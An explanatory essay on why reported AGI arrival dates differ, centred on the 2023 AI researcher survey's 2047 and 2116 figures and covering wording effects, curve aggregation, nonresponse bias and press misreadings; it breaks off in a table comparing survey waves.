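# Why headline dates for AGI disagree: surveys, forecasting platforms and company leaders

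## What a single date for AGI leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Forecasters each set their own threshold for it, and some avoid the term. The forecasts come mainly from surveys of researchers, websites whose members post and revise predictions, and AI company leaders. News stories tend to reduce each forecast to a single year.

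A newspaper reader is likely to see three of those years, often side by side. The year 2047 comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. "About 2030" comes from *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, where the members' median answer was April 2030 in early 2025. The year 2027 comes from company leaders and from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Anthropic's leaders (2025), for example, told the White House that very capable systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

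The earliest and latest of the three dates are twenty years apart. Part of that gap may reflect disagreement about how fast AI is moving. But a year alone leaves out what is supposed to happen in it and how likely the forecaster thinks that is. Without both, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from disagreement about speed.

### A forecast is a curve

Most careful AGI forecasters spread their probability over many years. The standard way to express this is a cumulative curve, F(t), which gives the probability that the milestone has happened by year t. The curve can never fall, since whatever has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. The probability that the milestone arrives after year a but no later than year b is F(b) − F(a). If the curve levels off below 1, the gap between it and 1 is the probability that the milestone never arrives. The median date is the year in which F(t)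 = 0.5.

Suppose a forecaster writes her beliefs about when AGI will arrive on ten tickets, each representing a 10% probability: 2029, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2040, 2048, 2060, 2080 and 2124. Her most likely single year (the mode) is 2029, because it appears on two tickets. Yet F(2029) is only 0.2, so she thinks AGI is four times as likely to come after 2029 as by then. Her median is 2036, because five of the ten tickets have that year or an earlier one. Her mean, the average of the ten, is 2051. All three dates summarize the same beliefs, but the mode and the mean are 22 years apart.

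Forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail of late dates, because AGI can't arrive before today but could arrive arbitrarily late. Those late dates affect the mean much more than the median. If the last of ten equally likely dates were 2224 instead of 2124, the mean would move ten years later and the median wouldn't change. The effect is larger in real survey data. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw data of the 2023 survey, in which one group of researchers estimated how many years it would take until machines were 90% likely to be able to do every task. Their median answer was 50 years, and the mean was about 457,000 years.

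If the last ticket read "never", the tickets would have no mean, as *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note from April 2026, explains. Averaging the nine tickets with dates gives about 2043, but that is only an estimate of when AGI comes if it comes at all. The median can still be computed when one or two tickets read "never", which is one reason most published forecasts use it.

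The median also leaves out how widely the dates are spread. Suppose a second forecaster has ten equally likely tickets, dated 2033, 2034, 2035, 2035, 2036, 2037, 2037, 2038, 2040 and 2045. His median, the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%, is also 2036.

| Probability of AGI by | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | 0% |
| 2033 | 40% | 10% |
| 2036 | 50% | 50% |
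| 2040 | 60% | 90% |
| 2060 | 80% | 100% |
| 2080 | 90% | 100% |

A headline would give 2036 for both forecasters. But a minister deciding what to prepare for by 2033 would hear a 40% risk from the first and a 10% risk from the second. The second forecaster is 90% sure of AGI by 2040, while the first isn't that sure until 2080. Adamczewski therefore urges people to summarise the researchers' survey with two points on the curve instead of just its 50% year. In that style, the first forecast becomes "20% by 2029, 80% by 2060" and the second "20% by 2034, 80% by 2038".

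### What has to match before two dates are compared

Two dates can disagree, or seem to agree, for reasons unrelated to AI. To compare them, a reader needs to know what event each date refers to, who answered, how the question was asked, which statistic was reported, what the forecasters assumed, and when they answered.

The most important thing a single date leaves out is which event it refers to. Suppose one forecaster dates the first AI that can pass every exam a medical student sits, and another dates the first that can run a hospital ward for a month without help. If they answer 2028 and 2040, they may not disagree at all. Even a single website can ask about several events. Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and its median has been earlier, as it should be for an easier question.

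The date also depends on who is asked. People who build warehouse robots and people who build chatbots would probably answer the same question differently, because they know different obstacles. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reviews the groups that make these forecasts, and none is the obvious one to trust. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have to raise money. Published researchers know the technology, but most have no training in forecasting. People with a good forecasting record earned it on near-term political and economic events, so their skill may not carry over to AGI, and those on Metaculus seem to be unusually interested in AI.

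Wording can move a date even when the event and the people stay the same. Someone asked in which year driverless taxis will have a 50% chance of serving their town may say 2035. Asked instead how likely the taxis are by 2035, the same person may say 25%, without noticing the contradiction. Grace and colleagues found this effect on a large scale when they gave each version of their questions to half the respondents. Answers that gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50% date for human-level AI twice as far away as answers that named years. The researchers don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

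The ticket example showed how far apart a mode and a median can be, and the two do get confused in print. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objected that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year (a mode) with its newer medians. The phrase "as soon as" can also mislead, because it gives an early date from the forecast's range. A builder who thinks a house could be ready as soon as March but expects it in June is describing a single forecast.

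A published median can be a year that no individual forecaster would give as their own median. Suppose one person thinks AGI is 90% likely by 2040 and another thinks it is 10% likely by then. The average of their probability curves reaches 50% in 2040, though neither person's median is 2040. The averaged curve also rises slowly, which a reader could mistake for doubt on the part of both people when it mostly reflects disagreement between two fairly confident people. The 2047 date is the median of an averaged curve like this.

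Assumptions tend to drop out of headlines altogether. Suppose a forecaster puts 60% on AGI before 2100 and adds that, if it does come by then, the odds are even that it comes by 2045. A story that prints "2045" makes that year look like a coin toss. Her actual probability for it is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Published forecasts carry conditions of several sorts:

- Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science goes on without major disruption.
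- The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave its dates on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100.
- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much.
- Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects "powerful AI" if the scaling laws, the observed link between computing power and capability, hold for another year or two.

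A single date also leaves out when the forecast was made. Someone who said "in twenty years" in 2020 and says "in ten years" in 2026 has named 2040 and then 2036. Without the dates of the forecasts, this change of mind looks like a disagreement between two people.

A forecaster's median date can also move later just because time passes without AGI. If 2030 ends without AGI, the two tickets for 2029 in the first forecaster's hat are ruled out. The median of the remaining eight is 2040, four years later than her original date. (In symbols, the new median is the year t at which (F(t) − F(2030)) / (1 − F(2030)) reaches 0.5.)

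New evidence can move dates further and faster, in either direction. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues brought forward forecasts made less than three months before. A month earlier Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated the pace of progress. Todd's scoring covers near-term progress, so it can't show that any AGI date is wrong, but it gives some reason to think that people who answered in 2023 would name earlier years now.

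### Feasible or adopted, physical or cognitive

Two differences between definitions account for so much of the confusion that they need a closer look.

A single date for AGI doesn't distinguish between what machines could do and what they actually do. Suppose an engineer shows in 2035 that a machine can drive any garbage truck in a city, better and for less money than a person. The city's contract with its drivers runs until 2041, and the last of them retires in 2052. Automated garbage collection is feasible from 2035, but the city doesn't fully adopt it until 2052. The delay depends on contracts, licenses, wages and habit, and a forecaster who knows a great deal about AI may know very little about these.

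Grace and colleagues asked for the earlier date, when human-level AI becomes feasible. Their definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and tells respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year, whether or not it would choose to.

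Other definitions fall between feasibility and widespread adoption. The Metaculus question concerns a system that someone has devised, tested and publicly announced. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a system that is on sale and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labor it would replace. That test is stricter than feasibility but still far short of adoption, because nobody has to have bought the system.

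The other difference is between physical work and purely cognitive work, the kind a person can do at a screen. Suppose AI can do everything an accountant does by 2030 and everything a plumber does by 2045. A definition that covers only desk work gives 2030, and one that covers all work gives 2045. A milestone that requires every task arrives only when AI can do the last one, so its curve can never be higher than the curve for the hardest task. One physical job that is hard to automate can delay the date by decades, even if AI can already do everything else.

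The definition behind the 2047 date covers every task, so on paper it includes manual work. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only occupations that are primarily non-physical. Metaculus' harder question includes robotics. 80,000 Hours considers that too strict, because robots lag behind and an AI that could do remote jobs or help with research might still fail the test. Anthropic's requirement is in between. Its "powerful AI" should be able to control laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools through digital connections, which is a lower requirement than doing a plumber's job.

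### One forecaster, three dates

Together, the two differences mean that one person's views can produce conflicting headline dates for AGI. Ines, an invented forecaster, has settled views about three events. In the first, AI can do any desk job as well and as cheaply as a good professional. In the second, machines can do any job that well and that cheaply, including manual work. In the third, machines have actually taken over all of that work.

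| What Ines counts as AGI | By 2032 | By 2045 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all desk work | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Machines can do all work | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Machines do all work | 1% | 15% | 50% |

Her beliefs are consistent. Machines can't do all work before they can do all desk work, and they can't take over all work before they are able to do it, so the numbers can't rise as one reads down each column, and in fact they fall. Yet her median date for AGI is 2032, 2045 or 2070, depending on which row a reporter uses. Three reporters could each quote her correctly and leave their readers thinking that experts are 38 years apart.

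A colleague who really disagrees with Ines would have to dispute a number in one of the rows, for instance by giving desk work a 20% chance by 2032 where she gives it 50%. They could then argue about how fast AI is improving and which parts of a desk job are still hard for it.

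## 2047: the 2023 survey of AI researchers

The year 2047 comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the Berkeley-based research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, an event they call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They combined the answers into one probability curve, which reaches 50% in 2047.

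Nearly half of the researchers whose answers produced the 2047 figure never named a year, and the median answer among those who did was 2043. A headline such as PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* makes 2047 sound like a date the experts named.

### Who answered

Grace and colleagues started with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them and invited them in October 2023. About 1,600 of the addresses didn't work. Of the people they could reach, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question before the survey closed on October 24.

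All of these people had recently published at a well-regarded venue, but the median respondent had spent only five years in their area of AI.

To keep the survey to about 16 minutes, the researchers gave each person a random selection of the questions, so the 2047 date is based on answers from 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents. Most of the others got a similar question about occupations, which produced the much later date of 2116. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

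### The wording of the question

Respondents were asked to estimate when it would be feasible for machines to do every task without help, not when machines would be adopted, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

The date is later because machines must be able to do every task, and do it more cheaply than people. A machine that could wire a new house would not meet the cost condition if the job cost twice what an electrician charges.

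The assumption that science continues without disruption has the opposite effect. A researcher who fears a world war in the 2030s has to leave it out of her answer, so she gives an earlier date than she really expects. It is unclear from the wording whether a slowdown ordered by governments would count as a disruption, and respondents may have interpreted this differently.

### From 1,714 answers to one year

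Respondents were split at random into two groups. One group estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing). Each person's answers gave three points on their cumulative probability curve, each pairing a year with a probability.

Each person's answers gave only three points, so the researchers fitted a curve to estimate the rest. They used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that start at zero today and can have a long tail of late dates. The probability that HLMI arrives t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over more or fewer years. For each person, the researchers chose the k and θ that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the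 person's three probabilities and the curve's.

A researcher might answer 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those times.

The researchers then averaged the curves. For each future year they took the 1,714 probabilities, one from each person's curve, added them up and divided by 1,714:

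F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F₁₇₁₄(t)) / 1,714

The result is what they call the aggregate forecast. It reaches 50% about 24 years after the survey, in 2047.

The year 2047 is when researchers' probabilities of HLMI average 50%, not the median researcher's answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls the survey's result a "median estimate" of a 50% chance by 2047. The term is correct for the averaged curve, but readers are likely to think it refers to the median researcher.

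The curve-fitting looks like the most suspicious step, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found that the curves fit some respondents' answers very badly. One respondent gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But most were acceptable, and the aggregate hardly moved when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three points exactly.

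When respondents wrote "never" instead of a number of years, the researchers entered 100,000,000 years. This probably explains the 457,000-year mean in the raw answers, since four such entries among the 875 people who named years would be enough to produce it. The aggregate forecast avoids this problem because it averages probabilities. Someone who thinks HLMI will never come adds zero to the sum for each year, whether "never" is recorded as a million years or a hundred million.

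### 2040 or 2057, depending on the wording

The two groups gave very different answers. Adamczewski published the raw responses, before any curve-fitting or averaging, and these are the medians converted to calendar years:

| Chance of HLMI by | People who named years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | |
| 2033 | | 10% |
| 2043 | 50% | 30% |
| 2063 | | 50% |
| 2073 | 90% | |

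The row for 2043 shows that the wording changed people's answers. When asked to name a year for a 50% chance, the median person chose 2043, but when asked to give a probability for 2043, the median person chose 30%. People were assigned to the two versions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same views about AI.

After fitting and averaging, the forecast from the group that named years reaches 50% in 17 years, or about 2040. The forecast from the group that gave probabilities takes 34 years, until about 2057. The published figure of 2047 pools the two groups, so it isn't the 50% date for either version of the question. A newspaper could have reported the survey just as faithfully by printing 2040 or 2057.

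Grace and colleagues also found later dates from the fixed-years version in 2016 and 2022. Since the two results here are 17 years apart, a difference of a few years between this survey and any other forecast probably means little.

The researchers also estimated the date indirectly. They asked respondents what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extended that pace into the future. The median projection was 19 years, or about 2042. This is only a loose check, because it concerns single areas such as speech recognition rather than every task, and it assumes a steady pace. 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field than in the first, and allowing for that acceleration would make the projected date earlier.

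### How far apart the answers were

The curve that gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 also gives a 10% chance by 2027. Adamczewski's figures for the curve put the chance at 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. The probability therefore takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50%, and another 63 years to reach 80%.

Part of this width comes from averaging people who disagree. In the raw answers from people who named a year for a 50% chance, the middle 70% ranged from 7 to 50 years away (2030 to 2073). Among people who gave a probability for 2063, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 10% to 95%. Wording can't explain either range, since everyone within a group answered the same version. The researchers may not realize how divided they are. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% of a subset of respondents said "a lot".

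The narrow band labeled "95% confidence interval" along the aggregate curve in the published chart measures sampling error, meaning how much the average might have changed if the survey had happened to reach different researchers of the same kind. To produce a band like this, a statistician draws 1,714 people at random from the original 1,714, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average curve. After many such draws, the band covers the range in which 95% of the recalculated curves fall.

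The band can be narrow even when respondents disagree completely. If half of the 1,714 people were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047 and the other half were certain that it wouldn't, the average would be 50%, with a band of only about 2.4 percentage points on either side, even though nobody's own estimate would be anywhere near 50%. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Grace and colleagues make the same point about their own band, which is narrower than the one for 2022 because more people answered, not because their views had converged.

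### Averaging the curves or taking the median

Grace and colleagues could have combined the curves differently. Instead of the mean probability for each year, they could have taken the median one. Five invented researchers show what changes:

| Chance of HLMI | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| Researcher B | 2% | 35% | 80% |
| Researcher C | 5% | 50% | 95% |
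| Researcher D | 13% | 68% | 100% |
| Researcher E | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Mean | 20% | 50% | 78% |
| Median | 5% | 50% | 95% |

In the early years most people give low probabilities, and one enthusiast (E) raises the mean far above the median. In the late years most people are nearly sure, and one skeptic (A) lowers the mean below the median. The median curve is therefore steeper than the mean curve, and it looks like the forecast of a more confident person.

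Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted, including HLMI. His preferred method, which uses the median, gives a very similar 50% year for HLMI, but the choice of method matters more at the ends of the curve. Among people who gave probabilities, the mean chance of HLMI by 2033 was 18% and the median was 10%. At least 15% of that group put the chance at 50% or more, and they account for much of the difference.

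The 2047 figure is sometimes quoted with the claim that researchers see a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, a date that comes from the averaged curve. Among respondents who named years, the median date for a 10% chance was 2028, and among those who gave probabilities it was 2033. The averaged curve reaches 10% earlier than both partly because a minority expected HLMI very soon.

Neither the mean nor the median is clearly right. Every answer affects the mean, but it barely changes when an answer goes from unlikely to nearly impossible. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%, and if the second person says 0.1% instead, it only falls to 5.05%. Some forecasters prefer to average odds on a multiplicative scale (the geometric mean of odds), which would lower the combined figure from 3.2% to 1.0% in this example. That method doesn't work here because many respondents answered 0%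 or 100%, and a single 0% can make the whole result zero. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years, and he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

### Which researchers gave earlier dates

Forecasts within the survey differed most clearly by where respondents had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents as a group. They also gave significantly earlier dates than people with a first degree from North America in all three rounds that Grace and colleagues analyzed. The researchers don't explain the gap, but it means that the mix of nationalities at AI conferences affects the headline year, even if nobody's opinion changes.

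Respondents' years in the field and citation counts had no significant effect on the dates they gave. The choice of conferences also had no significant effect. Authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the only two conferences in the 2022 survey, differed by about three months from authors at the four conferences added in 2023.

### The 85% who didn't answer

The most common objection to the survey is that most of the people invited didn't take part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results, suggested that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a related concern, that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both worried and optimistic researchers may expect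 AI to advance quickly. If either group was overrepresented, 2047 would be too early.

A low response rate biases a result only if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently, but it makes any such bias larger. If the 85% who didn't respond would have given probabilities 10 points lower on average, the average for the whole population would be 8.5 points lower than the respondents' average. Around the middle of the century, the respondents' average probability rises by about one percentage point a year, so the 50% date would be most of a decade later.

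Katja Grace, who has led every round of the survey, answered the critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She first argues that a 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited people in a similar way, had a 4% response rate.

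Her stronger argument is that people had little chance to opt in or out based on their opinions. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes an earlier trial in which the team offered money to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team decided to pay everyone. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished it. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have made up much of the sample.

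The team also looked up public information on samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Most such characteristics had no significant link with people's answers about HLMI. Researchers from Asia, however, tend to give earlier dates and were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, which makes 2047 slightly too late. About 39% of the respondents whose region is known had studied in Asia. If the share among everyone invited was about 46%, correcting for the difference would make the date roughly a year earlier.

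These checks make a large distortion unlikely but can't rule one out. Comparing job types and regions shows whether the right kinds of people answered, but two industry researchers from the same country can still disagree about AI, and perhaps only the one more excited about it replied. Much of the FAQ is also about a different result, the survey's figures on the risk of human extinction. The median risk estimate stayed the same when AI Impacts looked only at people who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. That is good evidence against one kind of bias in the risk figures, but it is little help in judging the dates.

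### An old and rough estimate

The answers are also older than they often look. The 2047 figure first appeared in a preprint in January 2024, three months after people answered. The journal version came out in October 2025, and PYMNTS then reported that researchers had released the survey "this month". Its readers could easily have taken 2047 for a current opinion, but the answers were two years old and the field had changed a great deal since. AI Impacts has since published another survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

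Grace doesn't claim much precision for the dates. The FAQ lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's weaknesses. People's answers change with the wording of the question, and they differ so widely that most of them must be far wrong. Grace and colleagues point out in the paper that the average of many poor guesses can still be good, but nobody can check that for HLMI until it arrives. She still defends asking, because governments already act on some view of the future when they decide whether to rush a technology or regulate it, and the guesses of well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever makes the decision. She advises treating the forecasts as "rough estimates" and a reason for urgent, more careful study, and not acting on the exact numbers.

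## 2116: the same survey's other answer

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked 774 other researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, which they call full automation of labor (FAOL). They fitted and averaged the answers as they did for HLMI. The resulting curve reaches a 10% probability in 2037 and 50% in 2116, 69 years after the HLMI date.

Chance decided which question a person got, and the questions are very similar.

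### Comparing the two definitions

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | "Unaided machines" | "Unaided machines" |
| What they must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| How well | "Better and more cheaply than human workers" | The same words |
| What to ignore | Any advantage of simply being human, as on a jury | The same |
| Feasible or adopted | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same words |
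| Whether the machines must exist | Machines "can accomplish" the work | Machines "could be built" to do it |
| Assumption about science | No major disruption | None |

The definitions differ mainly in that HLMI is about tasks and FAOL is about occupations, and even that difference is slight, because the FAOL definition refers to an occupation as "the task". A nurse's job includes taking blood, updating charts, calming patients and deciding whom to see first. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, so they can do the nurse's job. The same reasoning applies to any other job, which is why HLMI seems to imply FAOL.

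The reverse doesn't quite hold, because machines might be able to do every existing job and still fail at some task that no job depends on. FAOL also requires only that someone could build the machines. So if the two dates differ, FAOL should come first, yet the survey's date for it is decades later. Grace and colleagues call this surprising, though they allow in the 2024 preprint that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. A skeptic might say that a job includes more than tasks, such as a head nurse's responsibility for whatever goes wrong on the ward.

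### The gap in the raw answers

The gap doesn't come from the curve-fitting. It is obvious in the median raw answers that Adamczewski published, shown here as calendar years:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Year named for a 50% chance | 2043 | 2093 |
| Chance given for 2033 | 10% | 0% |
| Chance given for 2043 | 30% | 2% |
| Chance given for 2063 | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance given for 2073 | Not asked | 10% |

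The finding that there is a gap is much more reliable than the exact year 2116. About half of the FAOL group gave probabilities for fixed years, the last of which was 2073. On average, they put the chance of FAOL by then at 25%. Their curves after 2073 are extrapolations, and 2116 is 43 years later.

The averaged curve is also very flat. When Adamczewski reran the original method, he got a 20% chance by 2051, 50% by 2110 and 80% by 2843. Between 2051 and 2110 the probability rises by only about half a percentage point a year, so a three-point difference is enough to move the 50% date from 2110 to 2116.

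Perhaps few respondents held a view close to the average. Adamczewski looked at the chance of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 on each respondent's curve, and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

### Possible explanations

The gap also appeared in earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports the 2016 round, describes FAOL as a "logically similar question that emphasized consequences for employment", one of three designed to get at the same forecast. Respondents put HLMI 45 years away and FAOL 122 years away. The gap was more than 60 years in 2022 as well, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for it.

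If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people's answers changed because of how the researchers asked. We still wouldn't know which part of the questioning made the difference.

One possible explanation is the set of questions that came before FAOL. The researchers first asked when machines would be able to do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just said 2110 for one of the last jobs can't sensibly give an earlier date for all jobs. Respondents weren't asked to think of such an occupation before the HLMI question, so they may have given earlier dates for HLMI.

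Thinking about a last job doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because a similar gap appeared in the 2016 results for a single named job. Respondents who studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and the automation of AI researchers 109 years away. For those who studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. Taken literally, these answers mean that machines could do every task decades before they could do the respondents' own job.

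Another candidate is the assumption that science continues without major disruption, which only the HLMI question included. Respondents who expected a war or a collapse could have allowed for it in their FAOL dates but not in their HLMI dates. The raw answers show how much disruption they would have had to expect. Among people who gave probabilities, the average chance by 2043 was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If the two events are the same and a disruption would rule them out until after 2043, then:

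12.3% = (chance of no disruption) × 34.7%

The chance of no disruption is then about 35%, so respondents would have had to put the chance of a major disruption to science within 20 years at about 65%, or higher if a disruption might only slow AI down. Few researchers were likely that pessimistic, so the assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

Respondents may also have misread the FAOL question. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues mention two possible misreadings, based on their experience of testing questions. People may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or they may have taken FAOL to mean that machines had actually replaced workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. The journal version says only that people may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the researchers do.

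There is some evidence against each misreading. When respondents suggested which jobs would be automated last, the largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which includes some manual work, came third with 56, and management and the arts were also in the top five. If physical work were the main obstacle, respondents should have named plumbers and roofers.

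Respondents in 2016 expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027 and do retail sales by 2031. They would probably have given later dates if they had been thinking about how union contracts and retirements affect adoption. They could still have switched to thinking about adoption when they reached a question that mentioned "full automation of labor".

Several of these causes may have worked together, and the published results can't separate them. A future round could test the effect of the earlier questions by giving some respondents the FAOL question on its own.

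### Why 2047 is the date people quote

Grace and colleagues give both dates in their abstract, and AI Impacts pointed out in its announcement of the results that the two questions "got very different answers". But other people who cite the survey tend to leave out the FAOL date. Adamczewski checked the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the preprint. Only seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

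With only seven articles, the true share that report only HLMI could be anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%, even if the articles had been selected at random. They were instead taken in Google Scholar's order, and two of the 20 appear to be versions of the same paper. The count also covers only academic work, so it doesn't measure what newspapers do.

Writers may have good reasons to prefer the HLMI date. More than twice as many people answered that question, and "every task" sounds more like AGI than "every occupation" does. The HLMI date also agrees better with other evidence. The projection from past progress was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues also list several judgment-based forecasts of AGI or similar milestones, with median dates from 2031 to 2060. The HLMI date is within that range, while the FAOL date is later than all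 of them.

But agreement with other forecasts doesn't show that a date is right or justify leaving out the other result. A reader who sees only 2047 can't tell that a small change in the question would have moved the date into the next century.

### How PYMNTS explained the gap

PYMNTS, a business news site, reported both dates in October 2025. It gave 2047 for human-level AI and said researchers did not expect full automation of all occupations until 2116. It interpreted the gap as "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation".

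Both dates are about feasibility, so the 69 years between them are not an estimate of how long society would take to adopt the machines. The researchers never asked about adoption, and no respondent estimated a 69-year lag, since one group dated HLMI and another dated FAOL. The gap is easy to misread because "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy in which the machines have already taken over. Some respondents may have read the phrase that way too.

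Because of this error, someone using the article to plan, such as a labor minister, could conclude that experts expect society to have seven decades to adjust once machines can do everything. The survey doesn't support that conclusion. If adoption takes time, that delay would be added to either date.

The article also left out the age of the answers, which matters most for the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Respondents gave that figure when 2027 was about four years away. It was about two years away when the article appeared, and a reader would naturally have taken the 10% as a current estimate. A subheading said human-level AI might arrive "decades earlier than expected", but the text below it said the HLMI date had moved by 13 years since the 2022 survey.

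### 2073: one date from both questions

Adamczewski thinks the survey should have a single headline result that draws on both questions. His pooled estimate puts the chance that it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

To get these figures, he combined the HLMI and FAOL answers. HLMI answers would have made up 69% of the set, so he drew repeatedly from the smaller FAOL group until the two questions had equal weight. He then took the median of everyone's curves instead of the mean. 2073 is therefore the year by which half the people in the reweighted set give automation at least a 50% chance.

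He argues for pooling because the questions are similar enough that, in principle, they should get the same answer. He treats them as two wordings of one question. He also thinks readers will remember only one number whatever the researchers do. If the researchers publish two, people can choose the one that suits what they already believe, and his count of citations suggests that they mostly choose HLMI. He is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement.

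Adamczewski himself raises the objection that researchers may not have a stable opinion to measure. If the homeowner says three months for the whole house but nine after going through it room by room, the average is six months, which she has never believed. The year 2073 has the same problem, since it is later than the median HLMI answer and earlier than the median FAOL answer in both versions of each question.

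Adamczewski replies that the separate results should remain available, but that scientists normally combine things that are partly alike. He adds that anyone who refuses to pool HLMI with FAOL should also reject the pooling behind the 2047 figure, which combines answers that name years with answers that give probabilities. His point about consistency is fair, but it is equally a reason to trust 2047 less.

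The equal weights are also a problem, because they depend on how many versions of the question the researchers happened to write. The 2016 team planned three approaches, including the extrapolation from past progress. Giving that approach a third of the weight would make the pooled date earlier than 2073, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

Adamczewski's range of 2048 to 2103 is easier to defend than his middle year. He would rather people quoted the range and, where there is room, how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of respondents put the chance between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

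## From 2060 to 2047: reading a change between survey waves

When Grace and colleagues published the 2047 date, they also reported that it was 13 years earlier than the date from the survey's previous wave, in the summer of 2022. With the first wave, in 2016, there are now three dates for each milestone:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
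| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| People asked about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| People asked about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

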